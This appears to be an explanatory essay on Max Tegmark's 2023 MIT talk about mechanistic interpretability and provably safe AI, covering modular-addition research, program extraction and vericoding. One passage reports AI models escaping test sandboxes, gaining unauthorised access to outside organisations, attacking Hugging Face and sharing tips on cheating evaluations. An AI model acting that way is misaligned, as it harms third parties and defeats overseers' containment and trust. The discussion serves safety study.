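# Max Tegmark's 2023 MIT talk "Keeping AI under control through mechanistic interpretability"

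## The talk and its argument

"Keeping AI under control through mechanistic interpretability" is a short talk that the physicist Max Tegmark gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 21 July 2023. It concerns neural networks, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people who build these networks can observe their behaviour but do not understand their inner workings, and engineers call such systems black boxes. Tegmark proposed using powerful networks to learn things, extracting what the networks have learned, and rebuilding it as ordinary software that people can prove is safe.

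Tegmark is a physics professor who worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years. According to MIT's *Max Tegmark*, he now studies the physics of intelligence, and his research group tries to make neural networks understandable. At the time of the talk he was also president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he helped found. Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes him as a leader, with Elon Musk, of that year's open letter calling for a moratorium on large language models.

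### The occasion

Kevin Burdge, Joshua Borrow and Mark Vogelsberger organised the meeting, a one-day MIT Physics Department event on large language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text. Tegmark had a fifteen-minute slot at 11:15 in room 32-123, according to the timetable in MIT's *The impact of chatGPT and other large language models on physics research* (2023). Most of the day was practical, and the afternoon covered research tools and teaching. The organisers had ChatGPT-3.5 write the event description and included their prompt below it on MIT's event page.

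Yann LeCun, of New York University and Meta, opened the morning by video link with a keynote on machines that can learn, reason and plan. Tegmark's student Eric Michaud spoke just before Tegmark about how networks improve as they grow, and an open discussion of the wider effects on society immediately followed Tegmark's talk. The Physics Department hosted the event, though Tegmark also belongs to MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, according to Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark*.

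The department posted a recording on YouTube, but no transcript seems to exist. The fullest written account is ChatTube's *Exploring the Risks and Trustworthiness of AI*, a machine-made summary with timestamps that gives the order of topics but not Tegmark's wording. The closest source for his wording is Tegmark (2023), *Provably Safe AI*, the transcript of a talk he gave that December, in which he made much the same argument to AI safety researchers.

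### Networks, weights and proofs

A neural network is a long calculation that consists of many simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output *y* then becomes an input for neurons further along. The weights determine what the whole network computes, and they are set by training rather than by a programmer. The network starts with random weights. A training program runs it on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The program repeats these steps many times. A large language model ends up with billions of weights, and its developers can read every one exactly and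 still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining its internal parts. The field's core hypothesis, according to Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), is that networks learn algorithms people could follow, because such structure helps with prediction, but that training doesn't reward networks for making this structure easy to read. The work resembles figuring out what a compiled program does without its source code. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, including Tegmark, hope the work will give greater assurance about how AI systems behave, but think the methods first need conceptual and practical improvements.

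The other two terms come from computer science. A specification is a precise formal statement of what a program must do or must never do. The specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers would require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, with no number smaller than the one before it. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that the program meets its specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, including those nobody thought to test. It may be far too long for a person to read, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark said 350 lines of Python were enough for a proof checker.

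### What Tegmark argued

Tegmark opened with warnings about extinction, which well-known researchers and the heads of leading AI companies had called a global priority in a statement about AI risk in May 2023. He then urged physicists to join the field of mechanistic interpretability. He argued that it was small but moving quickly, and that the ordinary habits of experimental science were useful in it. Unlike people who study brains, researchers in this field can observe every neuron and weight in a network, alter any of them, and run the same input again to see what changes.

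Tegmark gave the field three aims: to diagnose how trustworthy a system is, to make it more trustworthy, and to guarantee that it is. These aims require very different amounts of understanding, because a partial diagnosis can still catch a serious fault, while a guarantee has to account for everything that could matter. To reach the guarantee, he proposed extracting the knowledge from the network and formally verifying the result, so that nobody would have to verify the network itself.

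His example was addition modulo 59, which wraps around at 59 as hours do on a clock, so 40 + 30 gives 11. A network trained on this task learned to represent the numbers in a geometric pattern that let it answer sums outside its training examples. Tegmark also showed experiments on what he called phase transitions, a term from physics. In these, a small change to the training settings can determine whether a network learns the general rule, memorises its examples or learns nothing. He ended by inviting physicists to collaborate and to study neural networks as they would any other complex physical system.

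The recording runs past fifteen minutes because it includes questions. Asked about language models in high-stakes roles, Tegmark said they should not be in charge. He said they are good at finding patterns in data, and that people should then extract those patterns and re-implement them with another technique that allows a proof of safety. He also raised the possibility of a single theory of phase transitions in learning, with links to thermodynamics.

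The talk drew very little published response. The one direct write-up that a search turns up, a short undated piece on the technology site Geeky Gadgets, covers the extinction risk and the appeal to physicists. It credits Tegmark with the term "mechanistic interpretability", which other researchers were already using, and leaves out the extraction of code and the proofs, the distinctive part of the proposal. Most reactions concern the wider programme, which Tegmark has kept restating. Tegmark and Omohundro set it out at length in *Provably safe systems* in September 2023, and Tegmark still describes exporting learned algorithms into verified code as the field's ultimate challenge in *Neural network interpretability* (2026).

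### The five premises

Tegmark did not number the steps of his argument, but it needs five of them:

1. AI that may exceed human ability should not run high-stakes systems as a black box.
2. Trained networks contain algorithms that people can understand.
3. People or machines can extract these algorithms as ordinary code.
4. A proof can show that the code meets a specification.
5. A system that meets its specification stays under human control.

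Premise 1 is a rule about what people should do, and it does not depend on the other four, which are factual claims. If networks proved impossible to understand, one could still hold that nobody should put them in charge of a power grid, though the rule would be much harder to follow because there would be no verified replacement. If the rule is wrong, premises 2 to 5 still describe a good way to write reliable software, but they lose most of their urgency.

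Tegmark (2025) later illustrated the rule with an example in *Provably Safe AI*. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, nobody would send Bengio up to steer. They would ask him to write the algorithm as code and then verify the code. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark goes further and says he would trust a superintelligence only on the basis of proof, because even a very clever system cannot do what is impossible.

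### Is the first premise right?

LeCun, who had given the keynote that morning, was the obvious person to disagree. A month earlier, on 22 June 2023, he and Tegmark had been opponents at a Munk Debate in Toronto, a public debate with an audience vote. They debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio argued alongside Tegmark, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell alongside LeCun. Griffiths (2023) interviewed all four beforehand, and the transcripts give their positions.

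LeCun's main point was that AI safety is an engineering problem like any other. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, because the turbojet did not yet exist, and he thought the same holds for human-level AI. Such AI, he argued, will not appear by accident. People will build it in stages, run early versions in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) where they can switch them off, and improve them as they learn. The machines will not want to dominate anyone, because that drive comes from human evolution and engineers have no reason to copy it. If a safe version proves impossible, people will not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

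LeCun was closer to Tegmark on present-day language models than the debate format suggests. He called them "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable designs that could reason and plan would replace them within five years. He had his own design in mind but admitted that nobody had built it or knew whether it would work. So the two men agreed that nobody should scale up a language model to human level and trust it, but they disagreed about whether anybody would do so.

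Tegmark thought competition would push people to hand decisions to AI systems. In the interview he listed old advice about powerful AI, such as not connecting it to the internet and not teaching it to write code, and pointed out that companies had already ignored this advice under commercial pressure. He expected the same with decisions, because a company that refused to let an AI system run it would lose to one that agreed, and an army without AI generals would lose to an army with them. This seems the better account of the incentives, since a firm that hands decisions to an AI system collects the profit at once and shares the risk with everyone else, whereas nuclear-powered cars would have endangered their own buyers from the first day.

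Mitchell raised a different objection. She told Griffiths that these systems have no desires or agency and that reports to the contrary tend to leave out how much a human was doing. Her example was the story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve an online test for it. In her account, a person had been prompting the model and typing everything in. That is a fair correction to the reporting, but premise 1 doesn't depend on agency. A black box with no goals can still fail in a situation its designers never tried, and that failure will be serious if it is running a hospital or a missile system.

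The audience vote is inconclusive. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing towards LeCun and Mitchell. A comment on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), a post by von Wendt, who sides with Tegmark, puts support for the motion at 67% before the debate and 64% after it. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email.

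A harder objection draws on Tegmark's frequent comparison of AI with drugs. He wants AI companies to satisfy a regulator before they sell, as drug companies do. But regulators approve drugs on the results of trials, and doctors have used some medicines for decades without knowing quite how they work, so one might argue that trials should be enough for neural networks too. Tegmark partly concedes this. In December 2023 he asked for a legal ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability in all areas) without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", and testing alone could in principle provide quantitative bounds. However, the comparison with drugs holds only if the tests resemble real use. Unlike a pill, an AI system that can tell a test from real use might act differently in the test, which is why premise 1 is about AI that may exceed human ability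 and not about every black box.

Events in 2026 bear on LeCun's sandbox in particular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic explained in September that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected it. OpenAI had a more troubling case. In July, several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and two outside firms later published technical reports on the incident, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's agents also took over a wiki and used it as a message board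 for tips on cheating in their evaluations. The company called this a case of misalignment, meaning that the system did not follow human intentions, in a statement on X reported by Fortune (2026).

LeCun could reply that a misconfigured network connection is the kind of fault that engineers find and fix, which is a reasonable answer for the Anthropic cases. It works less well for a model that escapes an environment its makers had isolated on purpose. Not all the known cases come from tests, either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes that most of them happened in real use.

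The incidents also suggest that premise 1 is too narrow. It only rules out putting a black box in charge of a high-stakes system, but nobody had put these models in charge of Hugging Face or the three organisations, which they got into from outside. As a rule about where to deploy AI, premise 1 would not have stopped them, though limits on what developers may train and test might have.

Anthropic found its cases by searching transcripts of what the models had done, without explaining the computation inside them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a first search of 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth incident, and the company then widened the search to 481 million and found no more. Such searches can show that a model went wrong, but Tegmark wants to rule out the failure beforehand, which requires something inside the network that a person can understand.

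## Do neural networks learn algorithms that people can understand?

Premise 2 is easiest to defend in the example from the talk, addition modulo 59. The example probably comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, though no transcript confirms this. Tegmark co-wrote the paper, which appeared a month before the talk. It uses the number 59 throughout, while similar studies used other numbers, such as 23, 53 and 97.

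### Two ways to add on a circle

The networks in the paper are small transformers, the design that large language models also use. A transformer first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. The 59 inputs start as unrelated symbols with random embeddings. The network is trained only on pairs of symbols with the right answers, and isn't given the order of the numbers, such as that 40 comes after 39. After training, the embeddings often lie evenly spaced on a circle.

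Neel Nanda and others had already worked out how one such network uses the circle, a method now known as the Clock algorithm. For 40 + 30 it works like this:

1. The network places both numbers on the circle. One step is 360/59 degrees, or about 6.1, so 40 lies at 244 degrees and 30 at 183.
2. It adds the angles and gets 427 degrees, which is one full turn plus 67 degrees.
3. It reads off the number at 67 degrees, which is 11.

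The network stores positions as coordinates (cosines and sines) rather than angles, so it carries out step 2 with identities from school trigonometry, such as:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This means multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other. Ordinary neurons are poor at that, because they only add up weighted inputs. Transformers also have attention, a mechanism that adjusts how strongly each input counts depending on the others, and attention can do the multiplying. For step 3 the network gives every candidate answer *c* a score, and the highest score wins:

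Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs and *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. The right answer scores 1. On the circle above, 12 scores 0.994, almost as much as the correct answer, 11, so a slight error could make the network choose 12. Networks avoid this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. On a circle where consecutive numbers are 17 places apart, 12 scores −0.24, and adding the scores from several circles separates the two answers clearly.

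Zhong and colleagues then trained a network whose attention they had fixed in advance, so that attention could no longer do the multiplying. The network solved the task anyway, by a method they named the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 40 and 30 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 213.6 degrees. The sum 0 + 11 also gives 11, and its midpoint lies at 33.6 degrees, directly across the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so each answer has two thin slices on opposite sides of the circle, and the network has to find which slices the midpoint falls in. It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The score becomes:

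Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The method is weak when the extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is small. On an ordinary clock face, 12 and 6 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, but 12 + 6 comes to 6 o'clock and 1 + 7 to 8 o'clock. All the slices meet at the centre, so a midpoint there gives no clue to the answer. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but the midpoint of 0 and 29 is less than 3% of the radius from the centre, so a little noise is enough to ruin the answer. Here too the network relies on several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not nearly opposite on another.

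Because the two formulas make different predictions, Zhong and colleagues could test them by keeping only one circle at a time in the embeddings. They compared each formula with the network's scores for every combination of inputs and candidate answers. In the network without learned attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. That network got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the two inputs, as the Pizza algorithm implies. A network with ordinary attention showed no such pattern and got every sum right with three circles. This is good evidence that the first network uses the Pizza algorithm, because when the researchers interfered with it, it failed on the sums where the algorithm implies it should.

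### Why a network finds the rule at all

A network can also train for a long time before it learns a general rule. At first it answers all its training examples correctly but fails on new ones. Much later, it starts to solve the new ones too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), another paper Tegmark co-wrote, explains it by how fast the embeddings are learned relative to the decoder, the part of the network that turns embeddings into answers.

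The researchers worked mainly with ordinary addition and a simplified network that adds two embeddings and passes the total to the decoder. Suppose the decoder has learned that 6 + 8 is 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input and outputs 14 for 5 + 9, even if that sum was not in the training data. Evenly spaced embeddings make this work for every sum. But a decoder that learns fast enough can memorise each training example separately while the embeddings are still disordered, and then the network has no rule to apply to new sums.

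Liu and colleagues used this account to predict how much training data a network needs before its embeddings become evenly spaced. Each pair of training examples with the same answer gives an equation that the embeddings must satisfy, and enough equations rule out every other arrangement. For the numbers 0 to 9, they calculated that this should happen when the training set holds about 40% of all possible sums, and in real networks it happened at about that point.

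They also varied the decoder's learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and its weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero, which discourages memorising). They plotted the outcomes as a phase diagram, a map showing which kind of learning occurs at each combination of settings. It has four phases:

| Phase | Fits the training examples | Solves new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, less than 1,000 steps later |
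| Grokking | Yes | Yes, but 1,000 steps later or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No |
| Confusion | No | No |

A "yes" means the network exceeded 90% accuracy within 100,000 training steps. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation on the map, and better settings can remove its delay. The same four phases appeared when the team trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, the embeddings formed a circle just as the network became able to solve new sums.

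Physicists draw such maps for water, with temperature and pressure on the axes. The comparison works best for the 40% threshold, which Liu and colleagues derived from a theory that treats embeddings much like interacting particles, and then found in trained networks. The theory matched the length of training only roughly. The borders between the four phases, unlike the boiling point of water, are partly a matter of convention. A network that would have grokked at step 150,000 counts as memorising because it missed the deadline, and a later deadline would move the border.

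Zhong and colleagues found a different kind of transition. As they gradually adjusted the strength of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point, which came later in wider networks. They consider this closer to a physical phase transition, because the internal organisation changes while accuracy stays perfect. Anyone who tested the networks only by counting right answers would therefore miss the switch.

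All of these results come from small networks, and the general theory that Tegmark speculated about in the talk, with links to thermodynamics, is still a hope. An engineer can use a phase diagram to see which settings favour learning a rule over memorisation, but not to find out what the rule is.

### One task, several algorithms

The Pizza result supports premise 2, because people can understand the algorithm. But if a modest change in one setting produces a different algorithm for the same sums, an explanation of one network may not hold for the next. The two algorithms also don't cover most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% among those with two to four layers. The cut-off was strict, so some of the rest may have come close, but others had embeddings along a line or a looping curve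 in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those for later.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the variety is more superficial than it appears. They compare the networks' method with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result for recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a small set, and only 10 is in both sets.

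Because 59 is prime, it has no factors that would allow this exactly, but networks do it approximately, according to McCracken and colleagues. Each neuron in the first layer responds to a group of answers that sit close together on its own circle, and the groups for different circles overlap most at the right answer. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The team found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler designs, with one to four layers. Zhong and colleagues saw few circular embeddings at those depths, so many of the unexplained networks may follow the same template. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar view through geometry. Its hypothesis is that the different designs compute the same map from pairs of points to a circle and differ only in the intermediate steps.

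This partly answers the objection. The common template shows what kind of method the network has found, but a guarantee also requires the details. The template covers both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and the Pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite points while the Clock algorithm doesn't.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplies many of those details for two-layer networks in which each neuron handles a single circle. One neuron's output is a poor guide to the answer, but the errors of many neurons largely cancel, as in a majority vote. The researchers proved that when the neurons are spread evenly enough, their combined output has its highest peak at the right answer and two false peaks, each half as high, at double the first input and double the second. For 40 + 30 modulo 59, the true peak is at 11 and the false ones are at 21 and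 1. The proof replaces the networks' usual activation function with squaring, which is easier to analyse. That seems a fair simplification, since a trained network still got every sum right after the same replacement.

He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages. First the network memorises. Then weight decay trims each neuron to one circle while the network continues to reduce its errors, and accuracy on new sums rises steeply. In the last stage, the changes come mostly from weight decay, which slowly removes what is left of the memorised solution.

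*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that the embeddings form a circle by following the output layer, which forms one first. A standard theory predicts that a network with 97 possible answers will spread them over 96 dimensions to keep them as far apart as possible. A circle uses only two dimensions. It separates the answers less well but requires much less weight, so training favors it when weight decay is strong enough.

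Together these papers almost fully explain how a small network learns modular addition, which supports premise 2. But this took several groups about four years, even with the large advantage of knowing from the start what the network was computing. McCracken and colleagues still could not say why some networks use few circles and others use all of them, and they note that this question remains open even though people have understood the mathematics for some 1,500 years.

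### From small networks to language models

Nobody has a formula for what a language model computes, and critics think the approach fails for such models. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that large models are complex systems, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of what matters in terabytes of weights. They would rather have researchers study broad patterns in a model's activity than trace its mechanisms from the bottom up. Tegmark conceded some of this in 2025, when he co-signed a list of open problems that says current methods need improvement.

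Two leading laboratories have since lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. Nanda, who helped discover the Clock algorithm, co-wrote it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar move at Anthropic. The team there used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms in a model. It now gives more attention to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Neither change shows that full understanding is impossible, but both teams are among those who have tried hardest to achieve it, and they have decided that their time is better spent on other work for now.

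The most hopeful results came in late 2026 and concern single neurons. Researchers had long believed that most neurons in a large network respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, nobody can interpret the neurons directly. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second network instead.

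Cammarata, who helped find some of the field's evidence and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread that evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had estimated that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

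The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes, and Cammarata warns against relying on it. The general finding has independent support, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron is active for a fact about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for an unrelated fact about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name John in both cases. They also found that a model usually spreads a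 fact over many neurons, most of which stand for something related to the fact.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the neurons more strictly in Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying in a Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

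A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that these figures come from one model. It repeats the test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. So even if every neuron has a clear label, an explanation of a single predicted word gets longer as models grow.

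Other sceptics question the significance of the neuron results. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. That figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognisable job, while Hilton estimates how much of the computation anyone can explain.

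The neuron studies are all about understanding parts of a model, which is already useful for diagnosis, the most modest of the three aims in Tegmark's talk. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to help an auditor find behaviours that others had hidden in a model. They also used the neurons to detect harmful text, though this usually worked less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

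A guarantee requires understanding the whole network, and there is much less evidence that people can do that. Although a 2.9% rise in error is small for a description, it is large for a proof, since the rare dangerous case could lie in the activations that the researchers switched off. Of the work described here, only the studies of modular addition attempt to explain a complete network. Even there, researchers knew for years that each neuron handles a single circle before He and colleagues proved how a few hundred neurons combine to give the right answer. A language model has far more neurons, and nobody has produced a comparable account of how they work together.

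## Turning a learned algorithm into proved code

Tegmark's case for extraction rests on the difference between learning an algorithm and running it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights in tiny steps. Ordinary programs are hard to improve this way because changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it, and the broken version provides little information about what to try next. The number of candidates a computer would have to search to find a good program grows exponentially with the program's length.

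This advantage disappears after training. A trained network is just one way to do a calculation on parallel hardware, and a conventional program can do the same calculation as fast. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect that replacing the network won't reduce performance. That is easy to believe for a network that adds numbers but less clear for a language model, whose knowledge may include millions of facts and exceptions that can't be described in a form much shorter than the weights.

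They describe two ways to get the program. An AI system could dissect another system's trained network, or a language model could express what it has learned as code, as a physicist can write a formula for falling objects without knowing how their own brain predicts where a ball will land.

### Reading a program out of a network

The main test of dissection came half a year after the talk, in February 2024, with *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark co-wrote. It introduced MIPS, a method that trains a network on a task and prints the learned algorithm as Python, with no human help in between. The networks are recurrent, which means that they read their input one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS works in five steps:

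1. It looks for the smallest network that can do the task, trying larger and larger ones until one gets a whole batch of test examples right, and then searching back for the smallest that does.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights give exactly the same outputs, and training lands on one of them by chance, so MIPS converts the weights to a standard form and rounds those that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
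3. It groups the hidden states into clusters that could stand for bits (zeros and ones), or fits them to a grid that could stand for whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It finds formulas. Once the states are bits or whole numbers, the network's update rules become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces each table.
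5. It puts the formulas into a Python loop.

One of the networks learned to add binary numbers, reading a pair of digits at each step from right to left. Its hidden states, about 10,000 of them, fell into four tight clusters, as they would if the network were storing two bits. There are 24 ways to label four clusters with two bits, and MIPS tried them all and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit was the output digit and the other was the carry. The update rules are:

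output = 1 if an odd number of (carry, first digit, second digit) are 1, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if carry + first digit + second digit > 1, otherwise 0

For 7 + 3, or 0111 + 0011 in binary, they work like this:

| Step | First digit | Second digit | Carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

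The outputs, written from right to left, give 1010, which is 10 in decimal. This method, which engineers call a ripple-carry adder, is the binary version of the column addition children learn at school.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 and missed 13 of the ones that MIPS solved, though this comparison is now only of historical interest. More importantly, Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn, so in all 30 failures the network could do the task but MIPS couldn't extract the algorithm. Many of the tasks it solved were also very simple. Eleven required only the sum of the last few numbers or the number a few places back. MIPS recovered a running sum modulo 3, which is related to the modular addition in Tegmark's talk, but failed on the same task modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

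The failures had two main causes. The first was noise. The hidden states lay close to a grid, but MIPS matched a few of them to the wrong whole number, and no simple formula fits a table with wrong entries. A person could often see the rule in the table anyway. The second was that some networks computed with continuous quantities. For example, when the task was to report which number had appeared most often, there were no separate states for MIPS to find. This is the more serious obstacle for larger networks, because nothing in training forces a network to compute in whole numbers.

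Michaud and colleagues then proved the adder correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They translated the program by hand and wrote down what it should guarantee. They also had to supply statements that stay true on every pass through the loop, such as what the carry must be at each point, because the verifier needs these to reason about loops. They describe the result as a proof for any binary numbers, but the Dafny code fixes the length at ten digits. That leaves about a million pairs of inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. The example therefore shows how extraction and proof fit together, but exhaustive testing would also have been enough for this program.

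### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

Writing proofs by hand is too slow for large programs, so Tegmark wants AI to do it. The proofs are meant to protect people from AI they can't trust, but an untrusted AI can still write them, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

A formal proof is a string of symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, so nobody can find a proof by trying them all. A proof checker only has to test whether each step of a finished proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

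They also expected AI to make the search easier by splitting proofs into parts. If finding a proof of length 2*n* takes 2²ⁿ attempts, finding its two halves separately takes only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of a trillion.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that AI agents took under two weeks in 2026 to write a formal version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, which then checked it. Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages and took months of work to verify.

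People still have to trust the checker, so Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. People also have to trust the specification, since a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless. Finally, they have to trust the machine that runs the program and any compiler that translates the program into machine instructions.

### From dissection to vericoding

Tegmark's later talks focus more on having models write code than on dissecting networks. In 2025 he presented vericoding, in which a person writes the specification and an AI system writes both the program and the proof. He said that cats can't code and that people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into software. He conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at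 exporting what it knows. The abstract of his September 2026 lecture calls this "self-export".

In 2023 he and Omohundro had seen the same idea as a possible weakness. They noted that humans are the only species that can do this fairly well, so a model might need human-level intelligence to turn all its knowledge into code. The method would then become available only after people had built the kind of AI it was meant to control, which might be too late. In the 2025 conjecture, the same link between intelligence and self-description is good news, but the timing problem remains.

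Tegmark gave no measurements for the conjecture. Even if the share of a model's knowledge that can be exported grows, the amount left inside can grow too. If 20 of 100 pieces of knowledge can be exported from one model, 80 remain inside. If half of 1,000 can be exported from another, 500 remain. The safety of the plan would then depend on whether people were content to use only the exported half.

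Models are already good at writing programs on request, but this isn't the same as describing their own networks. A language model could add numbers using something like the Clock algorithm and still write the textbook method when asked for a program that adds, because the textbook method was in its training data.

### How well vericoding works

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, contains the main measurements from his circle. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, in Lean, and in Rust with a verifier called Verus. The team took them from earlier benchmarks, collections of programming problems and the documentation of mathematical software, and used language models to translate many between languages. In each test, a model received a specification with gaps where the code and proof should go. If the checker rejected the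 result, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all.

One task again asks for a program that adds binary numbers. Its specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the two inputs. The specification thus already defines addition, whereas MIPS had only examples to work from. The 62 tasks in this family, which involve arithmetic with large binary numbers, were still among the hardest. In Dafny, 48% of them were solved by at least one model, compared with only 13% in Lean and 5% in Rust.

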